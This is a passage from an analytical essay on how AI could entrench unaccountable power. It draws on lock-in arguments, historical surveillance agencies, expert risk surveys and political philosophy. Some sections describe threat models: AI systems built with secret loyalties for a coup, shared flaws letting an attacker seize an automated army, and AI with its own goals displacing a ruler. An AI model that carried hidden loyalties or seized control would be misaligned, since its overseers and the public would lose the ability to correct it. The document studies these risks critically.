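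The council works only if the threat of rebellion is credible. Each ally has a slightly different impression of what a challenger is offering and doesn't know what the others think. An ally who is undecided therefore has no idea how many will join, and treats every turnout as equally likely. If a rebellion needs a share s of the allies to succeed, she puts the chance of failure at s. Supporting the ruler is worth b, her share of the benefits, but only if the rebellion fails. Joining the rebellion is worth the challenger's offer, minus a punishment r if it fails. Setting the two equal shows that she rebels when

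offer > s × (b + r)

If b and r both equal 1 and a rebellion needs half the allies, the challenger has to offer more than 1. If the ruler automates enough of his forces that a rebellion needs 90 per cent of his allies, the offer has to exceed 1.8. If he also knows enough about his allies to identify every plotter and punish them three times as severely, it has to exceed 3.6. Together, automation and personal knowledge can raise the required offer beyond what any challenger can make.

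Boix and Svolik find some support for the theory in data on dictatorships. Rulers who share power through institutions stay in office longer and are less vulnerable to economic downturns, and, as the model predicts, changes in the balance of power affect whether legislatures survive. Meng adds in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a leader only when they strengthen potential challengers by giving other elites access to the state. By this account, a council that only meets and receives reports would not restrain a leader.

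The fictional Oversight Council relied on Apex AI, and the firms' own systems controlled what the other members learned. A council can keep its seats, votes and minutes long after it has lost the independent information that made it useful. Its members may realise this only when the actor no longer needs their support.

Power-sharing among allies makes it harder for one person to escape all control, but it also helps the regime last.

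### Why earlier regimes ended

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly every part of life, were bound to be short-lived or had merely been unlucky. If they were unlucky, a future regime might learn from their mistakes and last much longer.

Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. In China, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives and moved towards a market economy after Mao's death, as Caplan recounts on Econlib (2005). Caplan also attributes the Soviet collapse to a change of leaders, because Gorbachev's generation was not willing to kill on the scale that Stalin had (Econlib, 2010).

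Caplan therefore thinks that how long a regime lasts depends mainly on succession. A regime has to find new leaders who are as committed as the old ones, but contact with freer countries demoralises the candidates. Soviet party members, for example, could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours, which is why Caplan considers it the greatest danger. In a passage quoted on Econlib (2008), he estimates a 5 per cent chance that one will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand, though he admits that this involves guesswork.

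Few totalitarian regimes have existed, so there is little evidence for any general explanation. Defection by insiders also overlaps with succession, since a new leader may be the insider who defects.

### How AI might remove these causes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take up Caplan's question in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They say an important feature of the long-term future is locked in once its outcome, previously uncertain, becomes much less so. They also cite Toby Ord's definition, in which lock-in means that key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Both definitions describe an end state, and entrenchment is the process that might lead to it.

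People might want some kinds of lock-in, such as permanent basic rights, or a constitution that stays fixed while voters remain free to change everything else. The scenario instead locks in the subjects' inability to correct the actor.

Finnveden and colleagues go through the reasons why governments have fallen or changed course, and describe how an institution with enough AI might avoid each one:

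| Past cause of change | How AI might remove it | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat or influence from abroad | One institution dominates the world | No rival of similar strength |
| Leaders age and die | AI systems preserve the founders' goals | The goals don't drift |
| New technology favours other values | The institution keeps its lead or halts research | Control over research everywhere |
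| Insiders or the public rebel | AI systems replace soldiers and officials, and watch everyone else | The systems stay loyal |

An institution could preserve its goals by storing an AI system that understands them and consulting a fresh copy in difficult cases. It could reset working systems often, before experience changed them, and have other systems supervise them. It could also ask several copies and go with the majority. If three copies each have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about three times in 10,000.

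The institution could also afford to watch people closely. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, assigning one AI system to watch each person around the clock would cost $87,600 per person a year, or about $880 billion a year for a country of 10 million people. But the price of computing has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. At the fastest rate, the annual cost for that country would fall to about $3 billion after a decade.

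None of this has to be in place at the start. A regime could first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to secure itself for a few centuries. *AI-tocracy* describes a feedback between unrest and innovation that suggests one way control might help pay for better tools of control.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution of this kind could probably last for millions of years, but they mostly leave aside how likely anyone is to build one. Their argument assumes that the institution already dominates the world and that developers can reliably give AI systems the goals they intend. They are confident that the institution could store its goals and defend itself, but less sure that its AI systems would stay loyal.

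In an analysis by Anders Sandberg, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. This suggests that most dictators lose power for reasons other than old age. The analysis doesn't refute Caplan's point that new leaders change a regime's policies even when the regime survives.

### Harder to reverse or permanent

Rival states are the strongest reason to doubt that any actor's power could become permanent. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) observes that other countries and corporations have always been able to check the most powerful state, even the United States after the Cold War. He assumes, without argument, that this will remain true in the coming decades. Davidson and colleagues think that very rapid progress in AI might give one country extreme dominance over all the others, in which case the past checks on powerful states would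 be a poor guide to the future.

Rival states may also do little to help people inside a country. A neighbour can take in refugees and show that life could be different, but it may be unwilling to fight a state with powerful weapons. Even a successful invasion may only replace one unaccountable ruler with another. Competition between states also gives governments a reason to automate their armies quickly.

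Internal splits are most likely while the actor still needs people. A general who knows about the plan and expects robots to replace his soldiers has a good reason to act before the robots arrive. The heads of the army and the intelligence service may also disagree about whom the new systems should obey. These disputes could create chances for correction during the transition, when most of the chances in the simple model also occur. Once one leader controls all the systems, he has fewer allies who could turn against him.

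Technical failure is harder to rule out. Copies of one AI system can share a flaw that a majority vote among them won't catch. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a few shared weaknesses might let an attacker take over most of an automated army. A ruler who had come to power with such an army would face the same danger. Finnveden and colleagues say they are most uncertain about cybersecurity when judging how much control an institution would need, because centralised power might be more exposed to a single devastating attack.

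A ruler's loss of power doesn't necessarily give people back control. If his AI systems turned out to have goals of their own, he might lose power to them, and his subjects would be no better able to correct the systems than they had been to correct him.

Even people who take lock-in seriously think this scenario goes far beyond anything in the historical record. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the risk, says no past totalitarian state came close to the dominance it would need to rule indefinitely. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest points of his own case that this century could shape the very long-term future, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

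In the simple model, permanent control is possible only if the yearly chances of correction shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total, as they do when all three factors keep falling by a tenth. If the chance never drops below 1 per cent a year, because a war, a split or a software fault always remains possible, correction will eventually come. But there is still a 19 per cent chance that it hasn't come after a century, and a 7 per cent chance after two centuries. An actor could therefore deprive several generations of self-government without achieving permanent control.

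## Secret police and intelligence services that were or were not brought under control

An institution can go uncorrected for decades in a country that holds free elections. The FBI, America's federal police force and domestic intelligence service, began building its intelligence arm in 1936. Congress did not substantially investigate that work until the Church Committee did so almost 40 years later, according to the committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976).

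The FBI's history can be compared with those of the East German Stasi, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the police in Xinjiang. For each body, the questions are what it knew, who could audit it, what ended or limited its power, and whether AI would have prevented that. Answers to the last question are guesswork, since nobody can test how events would have gone with AI.

### The FBI under Hoover

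J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI from 1924 until he died in office in 1972, serving under eight presidents. By the mid-1970s, FBI headquarters held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) found that many of the people the FBI investigated were not suspected of any crime, and that intelligence agencies regularly collected personal and political information in which the government had no legitimate interest.

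Hoover kept some files, including material on politicians, in his own office. In 1975 the FBI gave the Church Committee the results of an internal inquiry into what had happened to them. Soon after Hoover's death, his secretary had destroyed the files she described as personal, so nobody knows exactly what leverage he had.

The FBI's covert programme against political groups, COINTELPRO, ran from 1956 to 1971. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get activists dismissed from their jobs, and spread false rumours that loyal members were informers. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) lists protecting national security, preventing violence, and maintaining the existing social and political order among the programme's purposes. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King a tape compiled from recordings made in bugged hotel rooms, with an anonymous letter that he took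 as an invitation to kill himself. King carried on with his work, so the case shows that an agency will use private information to attack someone, and that the attack can fail.

The attorney general and Congress could have audited the FBI but rarely tried. Even in 1974, Congress's audit office was still waiting for access nearly six months after the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee asked for a review.

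On 8 March 1971, a few activists broke into the FBI's office in Media, Pennsylvania, took about 1,000 documents and posted copies to newspapers and members of Congress. One document recommended interviewing more dissenters to make them think there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox", so that they would feel watched even when they were not. Another mentioned COINTELPRO, the name of a programme unknown to outsiders. Hoover ended the centralised programme within the year but, according to Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO*, left room for similar operations case by case. Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued to find out what the word meant and obtained the first documents in 1973.

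By the time the Church Committee began work in 1975, the Watergate scandal and press reports of spying by the CIA had made Congress more willing to act. New guidelines in 1976 restricted investigations of political groups to cases with some evidence of violence and crime. Congress set up permanent intelligence committees and limited FBI directors to ten years in office. In 1978 it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required a special court's approval for national-security wiretaps inside the country.

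About 200 FBI agents searched for the burglars but never caught them. One of the burglars had visited the office beforehand, posing as a student, to look for alarms. With today's facial recognition and phone location records, the FBI would probably have identified her within days. The later stages, when a reporter won in court and senators demanded files, depended much less on the technology of the time.

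### The Stasi

In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million people, about one informer for every 87 people. Its files fill about 111 kilometres of shelves. No court or parliament could inspect them. The minister in charge, Erich Mielke, sat on the ruling party's top committee and answered to the party leader.

On 31 August 1989, Mielke asked his regional commanders whether another 17 June was about to break out, referring to the 1953 uprising that Soviet tanks had put down. One assured him that it was not. The Stasi's reports that year described shortages, anger and a widespread wish to leave, so the dictator's dilemma had not completely stopped it from learning what people thought. It also had informers inside most opposition groups.

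The Stasi could not fix the problems it reported. Tens of thousands of East Germans left through Hungary after it opened its border with Austria. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The local commanders had no clear orders from Berlin and held back, and the Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In December, citizens who feared that the Stasi was destroying its files began to occupy its offices, and on 15 January 1990 a crowd entered the Berlin headquarters. People could read the files only after the regime had lost control, so the Stasi was brought under control before anyone could audit it.

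The Stasi had already identified many of the organisers, so AI might not have added much to what it knew. Machines that would have fired on the crowd in Leipzig could have mattered far more than better files, though they would still not have closed Hungary's border. When their shredders could not keep up, Stasi staff tore up papers by hand, leaving about 16,000 sacks of scraps that archivists have been piecing together since. With digital records, even without AI, they could have destroyed far more evidence before anyone arrived to stop them.

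### What the informers left behind

Some of the harm outlasted the regime. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, asked whether parts of East Germany with more informers still differed after reunification. A simple comparison would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily in places that were already poor or distrustful.

The number of informers in an area might reflect the character of the place, so the economists compared areas on either side of internal administrative borders. People living a few kilometres apart should be much alike, but some had more informers among them because of the Stasi's regional organisation. The economists combined this comparison with an instrumental-variables method, which uses only the part of the difference in informer numbers that came from how the Stasi was organised.

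Lichter and colleagues found that having more Stasi informers in an East German county led to less trust in other people and in institutions, and that the loss of trust persisted after reunification. They also found lower incomes, more exposure to unemployment and less self-employment.

The method works only if nothing else that mattered changed at the same borders. A regional party office that recruited many informers might also have run its factories or schools differently. The study compares more and less heavily watched areas, so it cannot show what East Germany would have been like with no Stasi at all. AI surveillance also might not do the same damage. An informer might be a colleague or a cousin, and people who learn that may become wary of everyone, whereas a camera gives them less reason to suspect their friends. If the effect on trust does carry over, people would be less able to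 correct the institution or AI system watching them, because people who distrust one another find it harder to organise.

### The NSA before and after 2013

The NSA intercepts foreign communications, but from 2001 it also collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what people said. From 2006 it did this with the approval of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a special court that Congress had created in 1978 to oversee surveillance after an earlier scandal.

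The court met in secret and renewed its approval about every 90 days. In 2009 the government admitted to the court that the NSA had been checking each day's new records against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the standard the court had set. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the NSA had broken the rules so often that this safeguard had never worked properly. The judges had security clearance and the power to stop the programme, but their information came from the government, and for almost three years they had relied on a false description. They then let the programme continue under tighter supervision.

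Congress's intelligence committees also knew of the programme. In March 2013 one member, Senator Ron Wyden, publicly asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong, but secrecy rules barred him from explaining why.

That June, Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked on the NSA's computer systems, gave journalists thousands of documents. The first one they published was a secret court order for the call records of Verizon's customers. Four months earlier, the plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty* had lost for lack of such evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could now prove that its records had been collected. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the programme. A month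 later Congress ended bulk collection of phone records. The phone companies kept the data, and the NSA had to get the surveillance court's approval for each search term. That court could also now appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side of a case.

Snowden had used his access as a system administrator to leak NSA files. In August 2013 the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said it would replace about 90 per cent of its roughly 1,000 system administrators with machines, so that fewer people had access to secrets. That plan required only ordinary automation, but AI could also replace the analysts who read and interpret the data.

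### Section 702 in late 2026

The 2015 reform left Section 702, which allows warrantless collection of foreigners' communications, largely unchanged. Congress had made the law temporary, so legislators don't need a majority to end the power. It expires unless they renew it.

Ending a surveillance power can take a long time. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection may continue until the court's latest yearly approval runs out on 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* In April the House had voted 235 to 191 to extend the law to 2029, with monthly reviews of the FBI's searches for Americans and criminal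 penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill. In late November members were still arguing over whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, and whether to require a warrant before anyone searches for an American's messages.

They were doing so without a public version of the court's latest findings. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* describes an opinion of 17 March 2026 in which the court criticised the search filters analysts were using. The filters reportedly let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approval, written reasons and records that the law requires. The government had until 13 September to declassify the ruling or publish a summary, and by late October it had done neither. In a fact sheet issued eight days after the ruling, the government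 said the FBI had followed the rules in 98.9 per cent of its searches for Americans and did not mention the court's criticism.

*Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article in Homeland Security Newswire, argues that these filtered searches escaped both the audits and the yearly count because the agencies did not log them as searches. If that is right, the privacy board's encouraging figures for 2025, which imply that about 7,290 of the FBI's 7,400 searches for Americans were proper, may be incomplete. The number of uncounted searches is not public. If there were 2,000 (a made-up number), all of them improper, then 7,290 of 9,400 searches, or about 78 per cent, would have been proper.

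The court found the problem and reportedly ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters, so the secret system still has some working internal audit. IBTimes UK reports that the Justice Department is appealing.

### Xinjiang

Outsiders know a surprising amount about the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the police system in Xinjiang that flags people as suspicious. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a Berlin security company reverse-engineered the app that officers use with it. The app prompts officers to record details such as a person's height, blood type and car colour, and lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. The system tracks people through their phones, identity cards and vehicles, and flags people who use an unusual amount of electricity for officers to investigate.

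Much of this seems to work by simple rules. For example, the system calls for an investigation if the driver of a car is not its registered owner. The researchers could not examine the central system because they had no password, so they do not know how advanced the rest is. The system also relied on a great deal of labour. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch people, and some of what the officials learned in people's homes went into the platform.

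The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) obtained leaked police bulletins and reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally arrested 706, so two thirds lost their freedom almost at once. China's government called the documents "pure fabrication".

Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses another leak, a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. One woman was listed because she had received four calls from a foreign number. When the researchers rang it, her sister answered. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 people on the list as close relatives, and two of the nearly 200 identity numbers also appeared on a Chinese court's public blacklist. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about a tenth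 of the detentions, but did not accuse any of those people of violence.

Officials were meant to provide a second check after the computer's. One who had worked with the system told Human Rights Watch that arrest quotas led his colleagues to detain people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with neighbours, which put innocent people in the camps. Later, when officials had more checks than they could carry out, they asked leading questions and recorded that everything was fine, which filled the database with invented answers.

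Within China, the police answer only to the Communist Party. The UN's human rights chief asked for access to Xinjiang in 2018 and had made no progress three years later, according to ISHR's *Breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*. In August 2022 her office's assessment found serious human rights violations that might amount to crimes against humanity, as Security Management's *UN Investigation Finds China Committed ‘Serious Human Rights Violations’ in Xinjiang* reports. That October the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the assessment.

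Outside pressure did change what the government said about the camps. The government kept them secret until October 2018, when satellite images and witnesses had made denial untenable, and then described them as vocational training. In December 2019 it said that all the trainees had graduated. No independent body could verify this, and the courts had meanwhile sentenced many people to long terms in ordinary prisons. The United States imposed sanctions on senior officials in 2020, and since June 2022 it has barred goods from Xinjiang unless the importer can show that they were made without forced labor. These measures penalize the policy, but they have not given anyone the power to inspect the platform or switch it off. By 2020 officials were also using the platform's data to vet applicants for police jobs and public services, and the company that built it had won a contract worth nearly $43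 million for a similar system in another region.

AI would make leaks like these less likely. The spreadsheet came from an anonymous source in Xinjiang, and the account of faked checks came from one of the people who faked them. Exhausted officials also spared some villagers by not checking properly, which software would not do. But long before the platform existed, the Party controlled the courts and newspapers that might have used the documents.

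### How the cases compare

| Body | What it knew | Who could audit it | What ended or limited its power | Would AI have closed that route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI under Hoover | Political activity and private lives | Attorney general and Congress, who seldom tried | Burglary, press, lawsuit, then Congress | The burglary, probably; the rest, less clearly |
| Stasi | Opposition groups, in detail | The party leadership | Emigration, mass protest, no Soviet help | Partly, if machines had replaced troops |
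| NSA phone records | Who called whom | A secret court and two committees | A contractor's leak, then courts and Congress | The leak, perhaps |
| Xinjiang police | Movements, contacts, phones, households | The Party | Nothing so far; pressure has raised the cost | No such route has yet worked |

In both American cases, official auditors were already in place, but serious correction began only after an intruder or an insider released documents without permission. The burglars risked prison, and the United States charged Snowden, who has lived in Russia ever since. The Stasi's files came out after the regime had lost control, so they helped hold it to account but did not bring it down. The Xinjiang leaks were as damning as anything taken from Media, Pennsylvania, but the police stayed in charge. Leaked documents therefore seem most likely to lead to correction where courts and legislators are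 free to act on them, so it is especially serious if an actor has leverage over judges or legislators.

Four cases chosen because they are well known cannot show how often leaks come in time. Suppose 40 services abuse their powers, leaks expose 10 of them, and nobody ever finds out about the other 30. A historian could study only the 10 that were exposed, would find a leak behind every one, and might wrongly conclude that such secrets always come out.

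## How likely and how bad it is, and whether good intentions would help

A few well-known scandals can't show how likely this scenario is, so the available figures are based on people's judgement. The main estimates cover related dangers, but none covers an institution or AI system that knows ever more about people who can no longer check it.

### What the estimates measure

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

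One of the 24 risks was power centralisation, meaning that AI concentrates power and resources in certain groups and so increases inequality. Eighty of the experts claimed expertise in it. On average, those who rated it saw an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were, and 11 per cent if they made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. Its average severity was 3.47 out of 5, close to the highest average for any risk, 3.49. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation, and only weapons and cyberattacks came up more often.

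The catastrophe these experts were rating was broader than the scenario in some ways and narrower in others. It included a total surveillance state and worldwide "authoritarian lock-in", but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion. One expert justified a rating by pointing out that ten companies, most of them in AI, make up 38 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. An authoritarian takeover that stopped short of global collapse or lock-in counted only as "severe", one level down.

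The 18 per cent average has a confidence interval of 12.1 to 24.8 per cent, which describes uncertainty about the average, not how much the experts disagreed. The average would also be 18 per cent if 60 experts had said 5 per cent and 20 had said 57 per cent. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, and that power centralisation was among the risks with more disagreement.

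The experts may also have been unusually worried, since some volunteered and they rated only the risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. They cite forecasting tournaments with estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for a catastrophe by 2030, though these used stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million.

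Tom Davidson, lead author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, estimated the chance of a more specific event, an AI-enabled coup in the United States. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he put it at 10 per cent, "but it's very made up". He thought it likely that a few companies would build superintelligent AI and that their leaders would want more influence. He was less sure that anyone would go as far as building secret loyalties into the AI, or that the loyalties would work. He suggested giving two such steps a 40 per cent chance each, which multiplies to 16 per cent, then wondered whether the total should be higher because either a company or a government could make the attempt.

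Davidson set no time limit in that exchange. The episode description for The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson* (2025) gives 10 per cent over the next 30 years. At a constant rate, that is about 0.35 per cent a year, while 18 per cent over five years is about 3.9 per cent a year. Both estimates could be reasonable because they concern different events. A coup could succeed without detailed knowledge of the population, and the welfare agency could escape correction without a coup.

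80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Its ranking also depends on how few people work on a problem and whether more work would help. It knew of only a few dozen people working on power concentration, so a fairly unlikely danger could still rank highly.

### Reasons to expect less

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. After researchers invent a capability, organisations still have to build products around it, change how they work and satisfy regulators, which takes longest where mistakes are dangerous. A model's high test scores are therefore weak evidence of how soon a government will let it run a benefits system.

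Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a very capable system has only the power people give it, and that people can limit its permissions, monitor it and keep the means to stop it. They expect much human work to shift towards supervising AI. They warn that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, a common response to fears of catastrophe, could itself concentrate power.

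Their argument is stronger against a sudden loss of control than against this scenario. They accept that AI could worsen inequality and help authoritarian governments. The welfare committee lost control over ten years, which is slow enough to happen with a normal technology. Slow change gives people more chances to notice and respond, but they still have to use those chances. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review failed to keep pace with AI-written code, so supervision doesn't automatically grow with the work.

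80,000 Hours gives other reasons why power might stay distributed. AI that improves AI may bring only modest gains, so rivals would keep up. Voters, the press and most people who now hold power would lose from extreme concentration, so they have good reason to resist it. A would-be ruler might also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on him. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that these reasons are weaker if people can't tell what is happening.

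### How bad it would be

Even if no one could correct the actor any longer, the harm would depend on what it did next. As a severe example, 80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. It also considers milder outcomes, such as AI producing so much wealth that people without political power might live better than today's richest. A ruler certain to stay in power would also have less reason to silence or torture critics, since much repression comes from fear of losing power.

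80,000 Hours doesn't find this reassuring, because spite and fanaticism would remain, and a secure ruler could break promises without consequences. A kind ruler could also make permanent mistakes. Many people in Victorian Britain sincerely held moral views that most people now find appalling, and their descendants could abandon those views only because nobody had made them permanent.

### The case for watching everyone

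Concentrated power could also prevent some disasters. A sole AI developer would not have to cut corners to beat rivals, and terrorists could not use a weapon that only one actor possessed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most developed argument of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, he imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials.

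The argument for mass surveillance has four premises:

1. If people keep inventing, they may find a technology that lets a small group cause mass destruction.
2. Among billions of people, some would use it.
3. Police cannot reliably stop people before they act, and no world authority can make every state do so.
4. Stopping research or changing everyone's motives would not work well enough, so governments would have to watch everyone closely enough to intervene in time.

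Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon, or 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If the police stopped each of them with 99.9 per cent reliability, their chance of stopping all 8,000 would be

0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03 per cent

To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping everyone, they could miss only about one person in 800,000. But if only one in a thousand of these people had the skills to make the weapon, there would be eight to stop, and 99.9 per cent reliability would give a 99.2 per cent chance of stopping them all. The case for extreme surveillance therefore depends heavily on how easy the weapon is to make.

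Bostrom does not claim to know that such a technology exists. He also warns that building this kind of surveillance system creates a risk that it will help a despotic government keep power, even if its builders never intend that use.

The first premise is hard to test. Nuclear weapons turned out to need materials that are difficult to produce, and some inventions, such as vaccines, are defences. No black ball has appeared so far, but that is only mildly reassuring, because if one had destroyed everyone, nobody would be left to discuss it.

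Davidson gives reasons to doubt the second premise in the case of biological weapons. He says in the AXRP interview that few people want everyone to die, and that AI should help develop defences against their attacks. Many more people want power, and some of them will already control advanced AI. This is partly why he ranks AI-enabled coups as a greater danger than AI-assisted biological terrorism, and second only to AI systems taking over by themselves.

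Governments might also manage with narrower controls than the argument assumes. They can track uranium, or require laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA, without watching what everyone does at home. Such controls would fail against Bostrom's imaginary bomb, but they may be enough for weapons that need rare ingredients or equipment.

Total surveillance might fail too. If the 99 per cent test from the earlier example covered 8 billion people, it would wrongly flag about 80 million. The people who ran the system would also be a small group with access to enormously dangerous technology, which was the original problem.

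Even if surveillance worked, people would have to compare its benefits with the risk of tyranny. Suppose it cut the risk of devastation from 10 to 1 per cent but created a 15 per cent risk of permanent tyranny. It would be worth having only if such a tyranny was less than 9/15, or 60 per cent, as bad as devastation. These numbers are made up, but anyone who defends the system needs to estimate each of them.

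The four premises might justify an actor that knows a great deal about everyone, but they don't justify freeing it from audit and correction. The actor would have to keep some methods secret from potential attackers, but it could still show them to some inspectors. Bostrom himself suggests a system that would work only if several independent parties gave their permission.

### Rule by those who know best

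In the *Republic*, Plato argues that a city should let its wisest people rule, just as a ship's crew should choose a captain for skill at navigation rather than popularity. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this guardianship and argued against it in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989).

Dahl says guardians would need to know what is good for people as well as how to achieve it, and would need the virtue to act on that knowledge. Technical expertise supplies only part of this. The agency's staff may know that a mother of two would be $40 a week better off working nights, but not whether the money is worth missing her children's bedtimes. Trusting an expert is also different from giving up control. A patient who follows a surgeon's advice can still refuse the operation or find another surgeon.

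An AI system might weaken the first part of Dahl's reply because, as Rost points out, a superintelligent system could meet the demands for knowledge that Dahl thought no human group could meet. If it had read the mother's messages for years, it might predict her preference better than she could. But people would still need evidence of its virtue. Rost also cites the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that knowing better doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule. If it did, a financial adviser who proved that a client was bad with money would have the right to take over the client's bank account.

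### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may let the slave do whatever he wants, but the slave still depends on the master's goodwill and has reason to keep him happy. Pettit calls this domination. He thinks a government can avoid it if the people it governs share control over it and can effectively challenge what it does.

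By this standard, good intentions would not solve the welfare agency's problem. If a new director scrapped the penalty for complaining and treated everyone fairly, claimants would be better off. But they would still have no way to stop her or her successor from bringing the penalty back, so a sensible claimant might still hesitate to complain.

A power that nobody abuses can still matter to people who care only about results, because someone may abuse it later. If a bad director has a 1 per cent chance of taking over each year, the chance that at least one does so within 50 years is about 39 per cent. This argument treats domination as a risk of future harm, whereas Pettit thinks it is already wrong under a kind master. Someone who rejects his view still has a reason to want checks, but might give them up for a large enough benefit.

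### Authority with a good record

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, gives a more favourable account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argues that an authority is normally justified if people would do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Someone with a serious infection has reason to get well, and she will probably do better by taking the dose a pharmacist specifies than by choosing her own, even if she doesn't understand the chemistry. Raz also recognises that on some matters, such as whom to marry, it can be more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly.

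This could justify some of the agency's power. If claimants who follow its advice on pensions usually end up with more money, they have a reason to follow it, even if they know little about its software. But they need a way to check that record. Rost identifies two problems with checking it when the authority is far more capable than the people judging it. Its actions may change society so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it. It can also anticipate and influence the measures people use to judge it.

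People could choose different measures, but they would have to know whether the new ones were any good. The agency's managers thought fewer complaints meant a better service. An overseer would need to understand claimants' lives well enough to see why they were wrong, and by then the agency may know far more about those lives than the overseer does. Some measures avoid this problem because people can check them directly. A claimant knows whether the rent money arrived, although she may not know how much she was entitled to.

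### When nobody can judge the ruler

In *Cognitive Comparability*, Rost argues that these theories all assume people can roughly follow and judge what their rulers do. He calls this condition cognitive comparability. Without it, citizens can't assess a ruler's reasons, check its record or tell when to challenge it. Rost applies the idea to an imagined superintelligent authority with a limited mandate.

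The authority in Rost's example already has good intentions, or at least tries to carry out its mandate. It also needs regular reauthorisation, and people have the formal power to override it. Rost still finds that it fails four of his six tests, and that better intentions would not fix these failures. Part of the problem is that a legislature that sees it handle one task well may sensibly give it another, and then a third, until the legislature has little left to decide, even though each decision may be democratic.

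On his account, checks that work independently for a central bank would fail together in this scenario. Suppose an institution has three independent checks, each of which fails 10 per cent of the time. All three fail together once in a thousand cases. Now suppose half of each check's failures occur because the overseers can't judge the institution at all, which disables all three checks at once. Each check still fails 10 per cent of the time, but all three fail together in about 5 per cent of cases, 50 times as often as before.

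The conclusion that a radical gap in ability weakens the usual checks is partly true by definition, because Rost calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer judge well enough for those checks to work. It is uncertain whether any real gap is that large. Rost replies to a related objection, that democratic standards were always going to reject a superintelligent ruler, by showing that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the tests can distinguish between ordinary institutions, but not that the gap between a future AI system and its overseers would be radical.

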